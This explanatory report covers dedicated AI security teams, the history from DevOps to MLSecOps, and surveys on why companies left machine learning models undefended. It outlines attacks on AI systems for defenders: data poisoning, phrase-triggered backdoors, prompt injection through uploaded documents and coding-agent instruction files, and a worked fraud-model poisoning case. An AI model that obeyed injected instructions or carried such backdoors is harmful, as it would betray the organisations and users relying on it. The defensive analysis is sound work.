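# Dedicated AI security teams and the AI application security role in large organisations

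## What is an AI security team?

An AI security team is a group within an organisation whose main job is to protect its AI systems from attack and misuse. The team's work covers the models, the data that went into them and the tools they connect to, whether the organisation built the systems or bought them. Some large organisations have set up such teams since about 2018. More recently, they have also begun to hire AI specialists in application security (AppSec), which is the work of finding and preventing flaws in the software an organisation builds.

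### Work that shares the name

People use "AI security" for several different jobs. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes between securing AI systems, using AI for cyber defence, and withstanding attackers who use AI. An AI security team does the first of these jobs. Analysts who use a language model to sort alerts are doing ordinary defensive work, as are fraud investigators who learn to recognise synthetic voices.

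MLSecOps is the practice of building security into every stage of developing and running machine learning models. The term sounds like machine learning applied to security operations, but ISC2, which certifies security professionals, explained in 2024 that it means "the precise opposite".

In practice the jobs overlap, because a defensive AI tool is itself an AI system that somebody has to secure. TechTarget's *What CISOs should know about AI runtime security* describes a scenario in which an attacker subverts an AI system that helps staff troubleshoot a network. The attacker learns the network's layout and can use the tool to hide signs of the intrusion. Knowing how attackers use AI also helps the people who secure AI systems decide what to prepare for. Barbara Cuthill, one of the draft's authors, told NIST's news service that every organisation will have to deal with all three areas.

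AI safety is harder to separate from AI security. In its narrower sense, it means preventing harm from a system that nobody is attacking, such as a medical chatbot that confidently gives the wrong dose. Safety and security in that sense differ by intent. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) distinguishes safety work, which aims to prevent unintended harm and keep systems reliable, from security work, which defends against malicious actors. Similarly, the Cloud Security Alliance's *MLOps Overview* (2025) distinguishes data poisoning, the deliberate corruption of training data, from data pollution, which is accidental. Either could put the same bad record in a dataset, but only poisoning involves an adversary who may try again.

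Many writers do not follow this distinction. The *International AI Safety Report*, for example, counts malicious use as a safety matter. Jailbreaking, in which a user coaxes a model into output that its developer trained it to refuse, falls under either heading because it involves both an adversary and a harmful output. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024) treats safety and security as different objectives that often call for different expertise, but observes that security can be a precondition for safety. Even careful safety training gives little protection if an intruder can replace the model.

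One workable way to define a security team's scope is to limit it to problems in which someone manipulates the system. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's catalogue of attacks, follows this boundary fairly closely. It includes misuse among the results an attacker may seek and excludes flaws, such as inaccuracy, that arise without an attacker. Usage has not settled, so a team's name is weak evidence of what its members do. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) reports that the need for a consistent AI taxonomy was still a theme at a NIST workshop in January 2026.

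### The parties in a large organisation

The chief information security officer (CISO) heads the security function, which historically handled firewalls, access controls, audits and incident response. Several executives in TechTarget's *From security to trust* say AI systems have added to those duties. Pritesh Parekh, CISO of the software company PagerDuty, now works with product and machine learning teams on model integrity and data poisoning. The CISO usually oversees several specialist groups. Application security (AppSec) staff review the design of new software and scan its code, and an identity and access team controls which people and programs can reach which systems.

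AI risks span these groups. SC Media's *What AI security means for enterprise security leaders* divides the field into four control problems with different owners. Policy and vendor-risk staff decide which AI tools the company approves. The identity team governs AI agents, which are programs in which a model chooses and carries out actions. AppSec handles flaws that arise from building models into applications, and fraud specialists handle deepfakes and other fabricated content. (This report classes fabricated content under defence against attackers who use AI, not under AI security.) On this view, the existing groups already have the skills, and the difficulty is coordinating them.

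Developer teams are separate from the security function. In AI work they include data scientists, who create and train models, and machine learning engineers, who turn a finished model into a service that other software can call. The Cloud Security Alliance points out that data scientists often lack experience building production software. A platform team runs the shared infrastructure that developers use to train models and make them available to users.

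Many products also depend on an outside model provider, a company that trains a model and sells access to it. The customer can test the model's answers, but normally cannot see the training data and has little say over when the provider changes the model.

### One product, from data to monitoring

AppSec teams rely heavily on automated scanning. A static code scanner reads source code and flags patterns that tend to cause flaws. A software composition analyser lists the third-party packages in a product and checks them against records of known vulnerabilities. These tools suit faults in code, but much of a model-based product's behaviour comes from data, the model's numerical parameters and text that arrives while the product is running.

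In the 2024 talk that ISC2 reported, Natalia Semenova, an AI security architect at the chip company Nvidia, gave the example of a chatbot that answers employees' questions about their pay and benefits. *Visualizing Secure MLOps (MLSecOps)*, a guide from an industry body called the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), sets out nine stages in the life of such a product, from planning to monitoring. The attacks below draw on that guide, with the chatbot added as an illustration.

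**Data.** The developers first collect benefits policies, past questions to the personnel department and the staff's replies. In data poisoning, an attacker inserts, alters or removes entries in this collection so that the finished model behaves wrongly. A code scanner doesn't detect this because the code is unchanged. In another attack, the attacker, often an insider, leaves the data unchanged but edits the configuration file that sets how much comes from each source, changing an even split to 70/30 in favour of the less carefully checked source. The guide classes this as a supply chain attack, meaning an attack on the components and files that go into a product. The usual validation checks may miss it because each record is still acceptable.

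**Training or purchase.** The company now trains its own model, adapts one that somebody else has published, or pays a provider for access. If it adapts a published model, it may download a file in which an attacker has planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular phrase triggers. The backdoor can survive further training. An insider could also swap an approved file for an altered one shortly before release. A model file consists largely of numbers, so a scanner has no suspicious line of code to match. Tools that try to explain why a model gave a particular answer still have limited ability to reveal backdoors.

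Cryptographic signing offers partial protection. The company signs the model file when it approves it, and the deployment software checks the signature before using the file. OpenSSF cautions that this works only if somebody verifies the signatures. A valid signature also proves only that the file is the one the company approved, so signing doesn't help if the file already contained a backdoor at approval.

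A company that pays for access to a model has no model file to sign, and the provider may change the model without notice. In Help Net Security's *Bellini Capital CISO on AI security governance and the limits of patching faster* (2026), Brian Blakley, CISO of Bellini Capital, describes his team's testing for silent updates. An ordinary change process starts when someone inside the company proposes a change, so a silent update doesn't trigger it.

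**Deployment.** Suppose the finished chatbot can read documents that employees upload and can update bank details in the payroll system. Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's, and a sentence hidden in an uploaded document could be enough. Scanning the code before release may not reveal the problem, because the code may contain no errors and the hostile text does not exist yet. Some of the instructions that steer an AI product do exist before release, in prompt files and in "skills" definitions that describe tasks for an agent. TechTarget warns that conventional scanners and composition analysers will not detect corrupt ones.

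Security staff often compare prompt injection with SQL injection, an old technique in which somebody types database commands into a web form. Developers can reliably prevent SQL injection by passing the user's text to the database separately from the command. The central difference, according to TechRadar's *Prompt injection attacks might 'never be properly mitigated' UK NCSC warns*, is that language models enforce no real separation between instructions and data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) calls language models "inherently confusable" and tells designers to limit what the system can do, using safeguards that do not depend on a model. For the benefits chatbot, that might mean a fixed rule that no bank details change until the employee confirms through another channel.

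Semenova's own concern was that an employee could ask the chatbot what the chief information officer would earn next month and get an answer, because the model had access to everybody's records. This would require no special technique. A conventional database can restrict each user to certain rows, but according to ISC2, reproducing that control around a model was a new problem for security staff.

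**Monitoring.** Once the chatbot is in use, the company watches its performance and traffic. At this stage, an attacker can steal the model by sending a long series of queries and using the answers to build a copy. Each query may look normal, so the evidence is in the pattern of use. A scan before release cannot show that pattern, so it is more useful to limit the number of requests and record who sends them. Attackers can also target the monitoring itself, for example by sending odd but harmless inputs until staff stop taking the alerts seriously.

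The product also keeps changing after release. If the company retrains the model on recent conversations, attackers can poison the training data through what they type, and each retraining gives them another chance.

Practitioners disagree about how unfamiliar all this is. OpenSSF holds that these attacks "do not map cleanly" onto conventional software risks, and that many of the defences work only some of the time, which favours an attacker who can keep trying. ISC2's account of Semenova's talk, by contrast, listed access management, threat modelling (a structured account of what could be attacked, by whom and how), digital signing and rate limiting, and concluded that "nothing is a surprise". What people had to learn was in the details, such as how to secure the interactive notebooks in which data scientists write code. The two positions are closer than they sound, because known controls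 deal with much of the access, supply chain and traffic around the chatbot, and are least adequate for the behaviour of the model itself.

### What makes a team dedicated

A dedicated AI security team is a named group with its own staff whose main job is AI security. It may be small, and it may report to the CISO or to somebody else, as long as its members do not have to fit the work around another job. Several other arrangements can look similar on an organisation chart.

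One kind of AI security team is a governance committee. Blakley told Help Net Security that a billion-dollar company close to the insurance business has an AI and Data Governance Committee, where heads of business units and operations meet the CIO, CTO and CISO to vet every AI initiative. A committee like this can approve a project or record that a business owner accepts a risk, but someone else has to test and fix the chatbot. It may also lack the power to enforce its decisions. SC Media warns of committees with no authority over how the identity team handles AI agents.

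AI security can also be a part-time duty. A security champion, for instance, is a developer who takes on some security work for their own team. Some executives also combine AI security with other work. In research by IANS and the recruitment firm Artico Search, 47% of firms with revenue of $10 billion or more had added the role of head of AI security to another leadership job, while 18% had a dedicated head (Infosecurity Magazine, *Head of AI Security Roles Surge in Large Organizations*, October 2026). A firm with a dedicated head may still have no AI security team, because the head may have no staff.

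An AI red team attacks its own organisation's AI systems, with permission, to find weaknesses. For example, it could show that a hidden sentence makes a benefits chatbot change a bank account. It is a separate job to design a rule requiring confirmation before such changes, get the developers to build it and check that it still works after the next model update. A dedicated AI security team may include a red team, but an organisation can have a red team without making anyone responsible for this other work.

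### Why the existence of such teams is a puzzle

Large organisations had been moving away from treating security as a separate department's job. DevSecOps builds security checks and duties into everyday software development and operations, so that security "becomes everyone's responsibility", in OpenSSF's words. MLSecOps applies the same principle to machine learning, with developers, security practitioners and operations staff sharing the work. A new specialist group for AI seems to go against this trend, which would suggest responding to AI products with more training for developers and better automated checks.

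The OpenSSF guide spreads responsibility widely, but the product security engineer is the only role it assigns to all nine stages. It also says that data scientists and machine learning engineers know much less about security, on average, than traditional software developers, and it advises organisations without the right expertise to recruit specialists or train people.

New kinds of attack are a reason for someone to specialise in poisoned data and tampered model files, but that person doesn't necessarily need to belong to a separate team. OpenSSF's scheme places the security engineer with the developers, and SC Media would leave the application work with AppSec. A company that has spent years moving security work into its developer teams needs a further reason to create a separate group.

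## How did DevOps lead to DevSecOps, MLOps and MLSecOps?

DevOps, DevSecOps, MLOps and MLSecOps are successive attempts to get separate groups of staff to work together on the same product. The word DevOps dates from 2009. Several years earlier, Microsoft had run into a similar division between its developers and its security specialists.

### Microsoft's halt and the Security Development Lifecycle

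Microsoft already had a central security group in 2000. *Inside the Secure Windows Initiative* (Howard, 2000) described it as a consulting and process improvement team that served many products. Its staff trained developers and helped them review their code, but serious flaws still reached customers. In 2001 two worms, Code Red and Nimda, spread between computers running Microsoft software. *What security push?*, a post from CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University, cites a Microsoft employee as saying that responding to a major flaw after release often cost close to $1 million. The author could not confirm the figure.

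In January 2002 Bill Gates told all staff that security should come before new features. Steve Lipner, Microsoft's director of security assurance, described what followed in *Interview with Microsoft's Steve Lipner*. In the last week of January, about four people trained 8,500 colleagues in secure programming. On 1 February everyone working on Windows stopped their normal work to write threat models, review code and attack their own software. An individual developer had to sign off every file. Normal development resumed after the end of March. SQL Server, Exchange, Office and other products then went through the same process for one to two months each.

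The idea came from the team behind Microsoft's .NET programming platform, which had stopped work for the same reason in late 2001. Microsoft's Glenn Pittaway told SecurityWeek that applying it to Windows at first seemed "ridiculous" because about 9,000 people worked on Windows. According to MCPmag's *Microsoft Exec Trustworthy Computing More than a Slogan* (2002), Lipner put the effort at 1,400 to 1,500 work years in two months and thought a colleague's estimate of $100 million was probably low. Gates told customers that the work cost more than $100 million, as Fisher (2002) reported in *Microsoft Shelled Out Millions on Security*.

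Microsoft could not repeat this for every release. Lipner and Howard (2005), in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle*, explained that the halts had compressed into a short period work that belonged throughout development. The Security Development Lifecycle (SDL) spread that work out again, and Microsoft made it mandatory in 2004. It worked as follows:

- At the start of a project, the central security team assigned the product team an adviser, known inside the company as a "security buddy".
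- During design, the product team wrote a threat model for each component.
- During coding, developers reviewed each other's work and ran static code scanners. They also used fuzzing tools, which feed a program malformed input to provoke errors.
- Two to six months before the software was complete, the central team carried out a Final Security Review, independently of the people who had built it.

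The central team considered threat modelling the most valuable of these steps. If the penetration test in the final review found many flaws, the team took that as a sign that the earlier steps had failed.

The SDL was an early attempt to spread security work among developers. Microsoft deliberately kept the central security team small so that product teams would remain responsible for the security of their own software. Even so, Lipner and Howard regarded a central group as critical to the SDL's success.

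The evidence that the SDL worked is encouraging but limited. Windows Server 2003, the first operating system that Microsoft built with most of the process, had fewer serious security bulletins in its first year than Windows 2000 did. Microsoft made the comparison itself, and the two products differed in other ways. Lipner and Howard themselves said it was too early for conclusive claims. Microsoft published the process in 2008, according to its *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022), and now also applies it to software that its engineers write with AI assistance.

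### DevOps

The SDL dealt with the division between developers and security staff. DevOps began with the division between the developers who wrote software and the system administrators who ran it. These two groups often had different managers, worked in different places and used different tools. dev2ops (2010) called this division the "Wall of Confusion".

In *What Is This Devops Thing, Anyway?*, a February 2010 guest post on the website of the Belgian system administrator Patrick Debois, Stephen Nelson-Smith described working in places where developers wrote and tested code on Windows, and administrators then had to run it on Linux with different versions of the supporting software. When something broke, the developers replied that it worked on their machines. Nobody could be confident that a release would work, so businesses became afraid of change and set up slow approval procedures,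 which delayed new features and fixes for users.

Debois met this problem in 2007, while working on a data centre migration for the Belgian government. In August 2008 the developer Andrew Shafer advertised a session on "Agile Infrastructure" at a conference in Toronto, and only Debois came, according to the software company New Relic, which retells an account by the DevOps writer Damon Edwards. In 2009 John Allspaw gave a talk on how developers and administrators at the photo site Flickr cooperated to release software more than ten times a day. That talk inspired Debois to organise the first DevOpsDays in Ghent late that year, according to SiliconANGLE (2012), which drew on an account by John Willis, an early chronicler of the movement.

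The word "DevOps" appeared later than the idea. jedi.be's *Devops-Origins*, a dated list of Debois's posts and talks, has titles from 2008 and early 2009 about "agile infrastructure" and the "battle between developers and sysadmins". The first title to contain "Devops" is from November 2009 and refers to the Ghent event. Willis believed Debois got the name from the Flickr talk. In *Patrick Debois on 5 Years of DevOps*, Debois called the name "kind of an accident", explaining that the conference was about agile system administration and needed a shorter title.

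Two practices did much to bring development and operations together. One was infrastructure as code, in which administrators describe the set-up of their machines in files that a program can apply. The files can go through the same version control and testing as the product's code. Debois explained in *T-DOSE 2010* that companies had gone from managing ten machines to managing a thousand, so configuring each by hand was no longer realistic. The other was the automated delivery pipeline. In continuous integration, developers merge their changes often and a server tests each one. In continuous delivery, the pipeline also packages the tested software so that it is always ready for release.

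Debois refused to write a manifesto because he thought it would limit the idea. As a result, DevOps has never had an agreed definition, and DevSecOps, MLOps and MLSecOps have inherited some of that vagueness.

### DevSecOps

The Agile Admin's *What Is DevOps?* counted security staff among the "Ops" from the start. In practice, according to OpenSSF, security often lagged behind because many companies still treated it as a check at the end of a release. Such a check fitted badly with frequent releases. Microsoft's Final Security Review, for example, needed software that was nearly finished and would change little before it shipped, and a team that releases ten times a day never reaches that point.

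Developers and security staff were again separate, as at Microsoft in 2002, but development now moved much faster. In 2012 Neil MacDonald, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, argued that DevOps needed to become "DevOpsSec". Other writers used "SecDevOps", but "DevSecOps" became the usual name.

DevSecOps moved many security checks into the delivery pipeline. Suppose a developer submits a change that adds a third-party package. The pipeline runs a static code scanner on the new code and looks the package up in a database of known vulnerabilities. It may also check that the change follows policy, for example that no storage area is open to the public. If a check fails, the pipeline can block the change within minutes, while the developer still remembers writing it. Practitioners call this "shifting left", because it moves security towards the start of a timeline drawn from left to right.

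OpenSSF points out that the tools that made fast delivery possible also gave attackers new targets, including badly configured cloud services and unvetted open source packages. DevSecOps therefore covers the systems that build and deliver software as well as the code.

Formal guidance followed several years later. The Cloud Security Alliance set up its DevSecOps working group in 2019, and OpenSSF dates the more detailed accounts of the transition, including a US Department of Defense reference design, to around 2021. Many organisations were therefore still working out how to do DevSecOps when they also had to start securing machine learning products.

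### MLOps

Machine learning brought back the division that DevOps had tried to remove. Data scientists trained a model and handed it to engineers, who had to turn it into a working service. The handover was harder than with ordinary software because a model can become less accurate after release even if nobody changes it.

In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley and colleagues at Google described the technical debt that machine learning systems build up. Technical debt is the maintenance work that a team leaves for later by building something quickly. They observed that the code that does the learning is a small part of a real system, surrounded by much more code for collecting data, checking it and serving the results. They also warned that "changing anything changes everything", because altering one input can change how the model uses all the others, which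 makes the parts hard to separate.

The Cloud Security Alliance dates the term MLOps to the same year, without giving a source. MLOps kept the automated pipelines of DevOps and added practices for data and models:

- **Versioned data.** The team records which data produced which model, in the same way that developers record versions of code. If a model misbehaves, the team can find out what it learned from.
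- **Drift monitoring.** Drift occurs when the world moves away from the training data. A fraud model trained on last year's purchases may start to miss fraud as customers change their habits, although its code is the same. The team monitors its inputs and accuracy for signs of this.
- **Continuous training.** When accuracy falls or new data arrives, the pipeline prepares the data, trains a new model and tests it. If the new model meets the team's criteria, the pipeline puts it into service in place of the old one.

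In *Machine Learning Operations (MLOps)* (2022), Kreuzberger and colleagues identified seven MLOps roles, which OpenSSF describes as a mix of traditional software, data and infrastructure responsibilities. Better cooperation among people in these roles does not by itself make a product secure. For example, continuous training can deploy a model built from poisoned data just as efficiently as a sound one.

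### SecMLOps and MLSecOps

The next division was between the people who built models and the people who knew about security. Help Net Security's *Applying DevSecOps principles to machine learning workloads* notes that data scientists usually write code in interactive notebooks, often outside the tools that DevSecOps covers. A data scientist without security training may leave a password or sensitive data in a notebook, and the company's scanners may never check it.

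Two names for the remedy came into use. Xinrui Zhang and Jason Jaskolka, of Carleton University in Canada, proposed one of them, Secure Machine Learning Operations (SecMLOps), in 2022. In *SecMLOps*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) developed the idea into a framework that matches threats and controls to each phase of MLOps and adds a security engineer to the usual roles. They applied it to a pedestrian detection system and found that security measures involved trade-offs with performance.

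The first use of "MLSecOps" is harder to date. One early promoter was Protect AI, which sells security products for machine learning. In an article for Forbes, its executive Ian Swanson wrote that MLOps was "morphing into MLSecOps", just as DevOps had evolved into DevSecOps. The article is undated, but it refers to the White House executive order on AI as recent, so it dates from late 2023 or soon after.

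Swanson divided MLSecOps into five domains: supply chain vulnerability, model provenance, governance and compliance, "trusted AI", and adversarial machine learning, meaning attacks on models and the defences against them. Trusted AI covers fairness and explainability, which go beyond protecting a system from attack. He also advised companies to buy or deploy model scanners, threat feeds and other specialised tools. Protect AI had a commercial interest in that advice. The company has also had some influence on open source practice, since OpenSSF's guide includes three of the company's free tools, among them ModelScan, which checks model files for malicious code.

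Industry bodies without a product of this kind to sell took up the name MLSecOps in 2025. In August the Cloud Security Alliance published an overview of MLOps, the first of four planned papers leading to an MLSecOps reference architecture. The overview explained why the subject mattered but offered no recommendations yet. OpenSSF's more concrete guide, from the same month, adapted a design by the telecoms company Ericsson and suggested tools for each stage.

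SecMLOps and MLSecOps are much the same, since both would build security into every stage of a model's life. Their main documents are proposals and contain little evidence of how many organisations work this way. DevOps started from practitioners' complaints and a working example at Flickr, whereas the promoters of MLSecOps relied more on the analogy that MLOps would need security just as DevOps had.

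### Which DevSecOps controls carry over

The analogy works well for the parts of a machine learning product that resemble ordinary software. The table below draws on the assessment by OpenSSF, which develops several of the tools involved.

| Control | What it still does for machine learning | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic signing | Shows that a model file has not changed since approval | Whether the approved file was safe |
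| Provenance records | Show where and how a team built a model, which helps it trace a suspect one | Frequent retraining makes a full history difficult to keep |
| Dependency scanning | Finds known flaws in the packages that prepare data or run the model | The model's parameters and training data |
| Software bill of materials (a list of a product's components) | Lists the conventional software in the product | Some formats lack entries for important machine learning components |
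| Threat modelling | Maps where data enters and what an attacker could reach | Existing tools need extending to represent training and data pipelines |

Dependency scanning may matter even more in machine learning projects, because they use many open source packages, each of which brings in others. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Hidden Security Threats Lurking in Your Machine Learning Pipeline* (2025) warns that one compromised package deep in that chain could affect the whole pipeline, and that conventional scanners often handle this complexity poorly.

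Provenance can also be more useful for models than for ordinary code. If a company learns that one of its data sources was malicious, records that link data to models show which models it has to retrain. A tool called GUAC can help trace these links.

Other controls work poorly for machine learning, partly because a model changes with its data. In ordinary software, a reviewer who reads a code change has seen most of what will be different in the next release. A retrained model can behave differently even if its code is identical, so the reviewer learns little from reading the code. A company that retrains a fraud model every week has 52 new versions a year to check. OpenSSF concludes that manual review cannot keep up with frequent retraining, and recommends automated validation and a quick way to return to an earlier version.

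Repeating the build is also a weaker check for models than for ordinary software. A security team can sometimes rebuild a program from its source and confirm that the result matches the released file exactly. A training pipeline is unlikely to produce the same model twice, even from the same data. OpenSSF therefore expects teams to rely on tests of "approximate" reproduction, which make it easier for a small malicious change to pass as normal variation.

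A model's behaviour and many of the defences are also probabilistic, so an attacker gains by trying repeatedly. Suppose a filter stops 99% of attacks. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts are rarely independent, and an attacker who learns from each failure may do better.

Security tests for models therefore tend to use a threshold instead of a pass or fail. OpenSSF suggests testing the model in a protected computing environment that issues a tamper-proof record of the model, the test data and the score. The deployment system then accepts only models that score above a set level. This prevents anyone from misreporting the score, but the test can only detect problems that its data exposes. For example, a backdoor that responds to a rare phrase will not affect the score unless the test data includes that phrase.

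Drift monitoring can also alert a team to a loss of accuracy without showing whether an attacker caused it. The Cloud Security Alliance warns that staff may mistake the effects of an attack for natural drift.

### Purchased language models and agents

MLSecOps developed around models that companies train themselves. OpenSSF's guide focuses on "classic" machine learning, such as fraud detection, because its authors saw a lack of guidance there. When a company pays for access to a language model, the provider carries out several of the guide's nine stages. The customer never sees the training data, so it cannot version that data or trace a bad answer back to it.

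The work that remains with the customer also changes. According to a comparison by the Cloud Security Alliance, teams that use language models keep versions of their prompts as well as their models, and teams that run AI agents must also track each agent's memory and connected tools. Any of these can change what a product does. An agent might behave differently on Tuesday because of something it stored on Monday, with no new code or model for the pipeline to check.

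Monitoring becomes harder for the same reason. A conventional model makes one prediction from each input, and the team can often compare it later with the correct answer. An agent takes a series of steps and may call several outside systems. Each step can look reasonable even when the whole sequence does something nobody authorised.

The industry has coined LLMOps and AgentOps for this work. The Cloud Security Alliance prefers to put everything under MLOps, though it acknowledges that this differs from common usage. A single name might prevent the work from splitting further, but it would not give the customer access to the provider's data or training process.

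Agents also affect DevSecOps itself, because developers now use them to write software. A February 2026 entry on jedi.be, Debois's website, explains that when a developer downloads a project and opens it with the coding agent Claude Code, the agent reads an instruction file in the project before the developer types anything or any automated hooks run. An attacker who can edit that file could use it for prompt injection. Checks in the delivery pipeline would come too late, because the agent may already have read the file on the developer's machine.

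## Why did machine learning systems go undefended in companies that had security teams?

By 2020 many companies had a security team and an established process for protecting ordinary software. Researchers then began to ask whether these companies also protected their machine learning models, and five studies from 2020 to 2023 provide most of the evidence. The studies mainly concern classifiers, forecasting models and similar systems, so they describe the situation before companies began building products on language models.

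### The five studies

Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft wanted to extend the Security Development Lifecycle to machine learning. For *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives* (2020), they interviewed the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for securing the infrastructure at each of 28 organisations. Sometimes one person held both roles.

The other four studies heard mainly from people who work with models. *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems* (Boenisch, Battis and colleagues, 2021) reports an online survey. In *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), participants drew their systems and marked where somebody might attack them. Several of the same researchers then ran a larger survey, reported in *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse,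 Bieringer and colleagues, 2022). *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (Mink, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) examines what stopped practitioners from putting defences in place.

| Study | Sample | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | 28 organisations, 18 of them with more than 1,000 employees | No start-ups; 22 of the 28 in security-sensitive fields; mostly US and European |
| Boenisch and colleagues | 83 practitioners, July to October 2020; 65% at companies with more than 200 employees | Unpaid volunteers, mostly working in Europe; 59% had one to three years' experience |
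| Bieringer and colleagues | 15 staff of European companies with fewer than 200 employees | Start-ups only; some participants shared an employer |
| Grosse and colleagues | 139 practitioners; about a third at organisations with more than 500 employees | Self-reported knowledge and incidents; about a quarter may have been academics without industry experience |
| Mink and colleagues | 21 data scientists, engineers and similar staff, hired for the interview through the freelancing site Upwork | Aged 23 to 37; no security staff |

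None of these samples is representative, so a count such as 6 of 28 shows that something happened in several organisations but is a poor guide to how common it was. Large companies were also hard to reach. Bieringer and colleagues approached two multinationals, and both refused after internal risk assessments, so their study provides little evidence about companies with a large security function. The date of the interviews is also uncertain, because the paper puts them in 2019 but gives the COVID-19 pandemic as the reason for holding interviews remotely.

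### What staff knew and did

All 28 organisations in the Microsoft study said the security of AI systems was important to their business. Only six were ready to assign staff to the problem, and all six were large organisations or government bodies. Only five of the 28 claimed a working knowledge of attacks on models.

The paper's introduction gives the number of organisations that lacked the right tools as 25 of 28. Its findings give 22 of 25, leaving out three government organisations that did not answer the question satisfactorily. The figures would agree if the introduction counted those three as lacking tools, but Kumar and colleagues do not explain the difference. They also report that three organisations secured their machine learning systems at the time and 22 did not.

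One reason was that security staff had more familiar problems to deal with. One analyst said the main threats were targeted phishing and malware, and that attacks on models looked "futuristic". Grosse and colleagues did not find that attitude in their survey two to three years later. But when they asked an open question about security challenges in AI work, respondents mentioned conventional security problems 35 times and attacks on models 21 times.

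Some security analysts also believed that someone else had already secured their machine learning systems. They expected popular machine learning libraries, such as TensorFlow and PyTorch, to resist manipulation because large companies had published them. Ten of the 28 organisations relied on machine learning services from a cloud provider, and one respondent expected the provider to supply robust algorithms.

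The people building the models often knew little about attacks on them. In the survey by Boenisch and colleagues, 24% of respondents had never heard of any of four attacks, although the questionnaire explained each one. About 65% said that securing models was important or very important, but they did not know noticeably more than the others. The respondent quoted in the paper's title added that their systems were mainly for research, not production, so the remark is weaker evidence than it sounds. Mink and colleagues interviewed 21 people, of whom nearly half did not know about adversarial machine learning and only one had implemented a defence.

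Several participants confused attacks on models with ordinary break-ins. One worked for a contractor that let outsiders query its models over the internet. He worried about adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model give the wrong answer, but thought an attacker would first have to get deep into the company's internal systems. In fact, an attacker can develop such inputs by sending queries and studying the answers. Another worked with financial data and relied on the security team as the first line of defence. That team could keep strangers out, but a client with permission to query the model might still extract data from it.

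Passwords, encryption and network controls keep out people who should not have access, but many attacks on models use access that the company has deliberately granted. This helps explain how a company with a competent security team could have undefended models.

Some models had more protection than their builders realised. Eight of the 15 participants in the start-up study mentioned a practice that would make a model harder to attack, but they had often adopted it for another reason. For example, one team sent uncertain cases back for retraining to improve accuracy. Such a practice is an unreliable defence because a team unaware of its security benefit may drop it to save time.

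### Undefined responsibility

Mink and colleagues asked their participants who was responsible for protecting models. Only one reported a dedicated team. Others named a security programmer, web developers or the IT staff, and one said the company's owner would be responsible for a breach. Two said that nobody was responsible or that nobody cared. Participants assigned responsibility regardless of whether the people they named knew anything about attacks on models.

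Where nobody was responsible for protecting machine learning systems, protection depended on individual conscience. One software engineer removed private information from a dataset without being asked, because he thought it should not be there. Others did only what their role or the company's rules required.

In the start-up study, four of the 15 participants also placed responsibility for attacks on models elsewhere, for example with another team or with the client. In the Microsoft study, some organisations looked to their service providers. Together, the studies suggest that developers relied on security staff, who in turn relied on suppliers, but the evidence comes from different companies and does not show this whole chain in any one of them.

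Boenisch and colleagues reported a somewhat better situation, in which the respondent, a group or a designated expert took care of model security in most cases. In their comments, some respondents named the IT department, the security team or the data science team, and some said that whoever deployed a model also had to secure it. But in some companies of every size, nobody was responsible.

The survey found no statistical link between company size and who was responsible for security. But its 83 respondents were spread across nine size bands and five possible answers, fewer than two people per combination on average, so the test could easily have missed a real link. Respondents said who took care of security, but they could name the IT department without knowing whether it had ever tested a model. Proposals for dividing these duties came later and don't describe what companies were doing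 at the time.

### How an attack passes between teams

Undefined responsibility is particularly harmful in machine learning because an attack can enter at one stage and take effect at another. Mink and colleagues give the example of an attacker who plants a backdoor by poisoning data during collection. The wrong answers appear only when the model is in use, but the company has to defend against the attack earlier, while collecting the data or developing the model.

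Suppose a bank trains a model to detect card fraud, and each stage belongs to a different team:

1. An outside firm labels past purchases as honest or fraudulent. A dishonest employee labels fraudulent purchases as honest whenever they contain a particular merchant code.
2. The bank's data engineers import the records. The format is correct and no values are missing, so the records pass their checks.
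3. The data scientists assume that the data is safe because it came from a colleague. They train the model and test its accuracy, which is normal because the merchant code is rare.
4. The security team checks who can reach the model and its server. Nobody has broken in, so it finds nothing wrong.
5. After release, criminals use the merchant code and the model approves their purchases. The fraud department sees some missed fraud, which every such model produces.

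Each team in this example has done its usual job. Somebody could anticipate the attack only if they knew where the labels came from, how the model learned from them and what a criminal could gain. When investigating it afterwards, the fraud department would have to trace its losses back to a supplier it may never have dealt with.

The interviews suggest that people working on machine learning systems often knew little about the parts their colleagues handled. Some data scientists did not know how their colleagues gathered or processed the data, and a data engineer knew little about how the models would use it. One participant's team trained on data from the client without doing much work on the data itself. Another participant described the information security team as "relatively isolated" and had never worked with it on a project.

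Monitoring did not make up for the separation, because none of the 21 participants monitored models for attacks, although some tracked accuracy or changes in the data. Kumar and colleagues wrote that security analysts could not see what was happening inside machine learning systems, so they could not investigate them as they would a server. The researchers recommended that developers log important events and send the logs to the monitoring systems that analysts already used.

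### Time, money and accuracy

Practitioners who understood the problem still had reasons not to address it. Clients and managers set most project requirements, and they rarely asked for protection against attacks on models. Company security courses covered passwords and phishing. One participant said short project schedules left no time or energy for defences. Another, who worked on military data, thought adequate protection would take three or four expensive specialists and cost millions of dollars a year.

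Defences can also make a model less accurate. A participant who worked on economic predictions said that a bank would not accept lower accuracy because it would lose money, so the security staff would have to adapt instead of the modellers. Whether to give up accuracy for security is a business decision that somebody senior ought to make openly. If nobody is responsible for the model's security, the modeller may make that decision just to meet a deadline.

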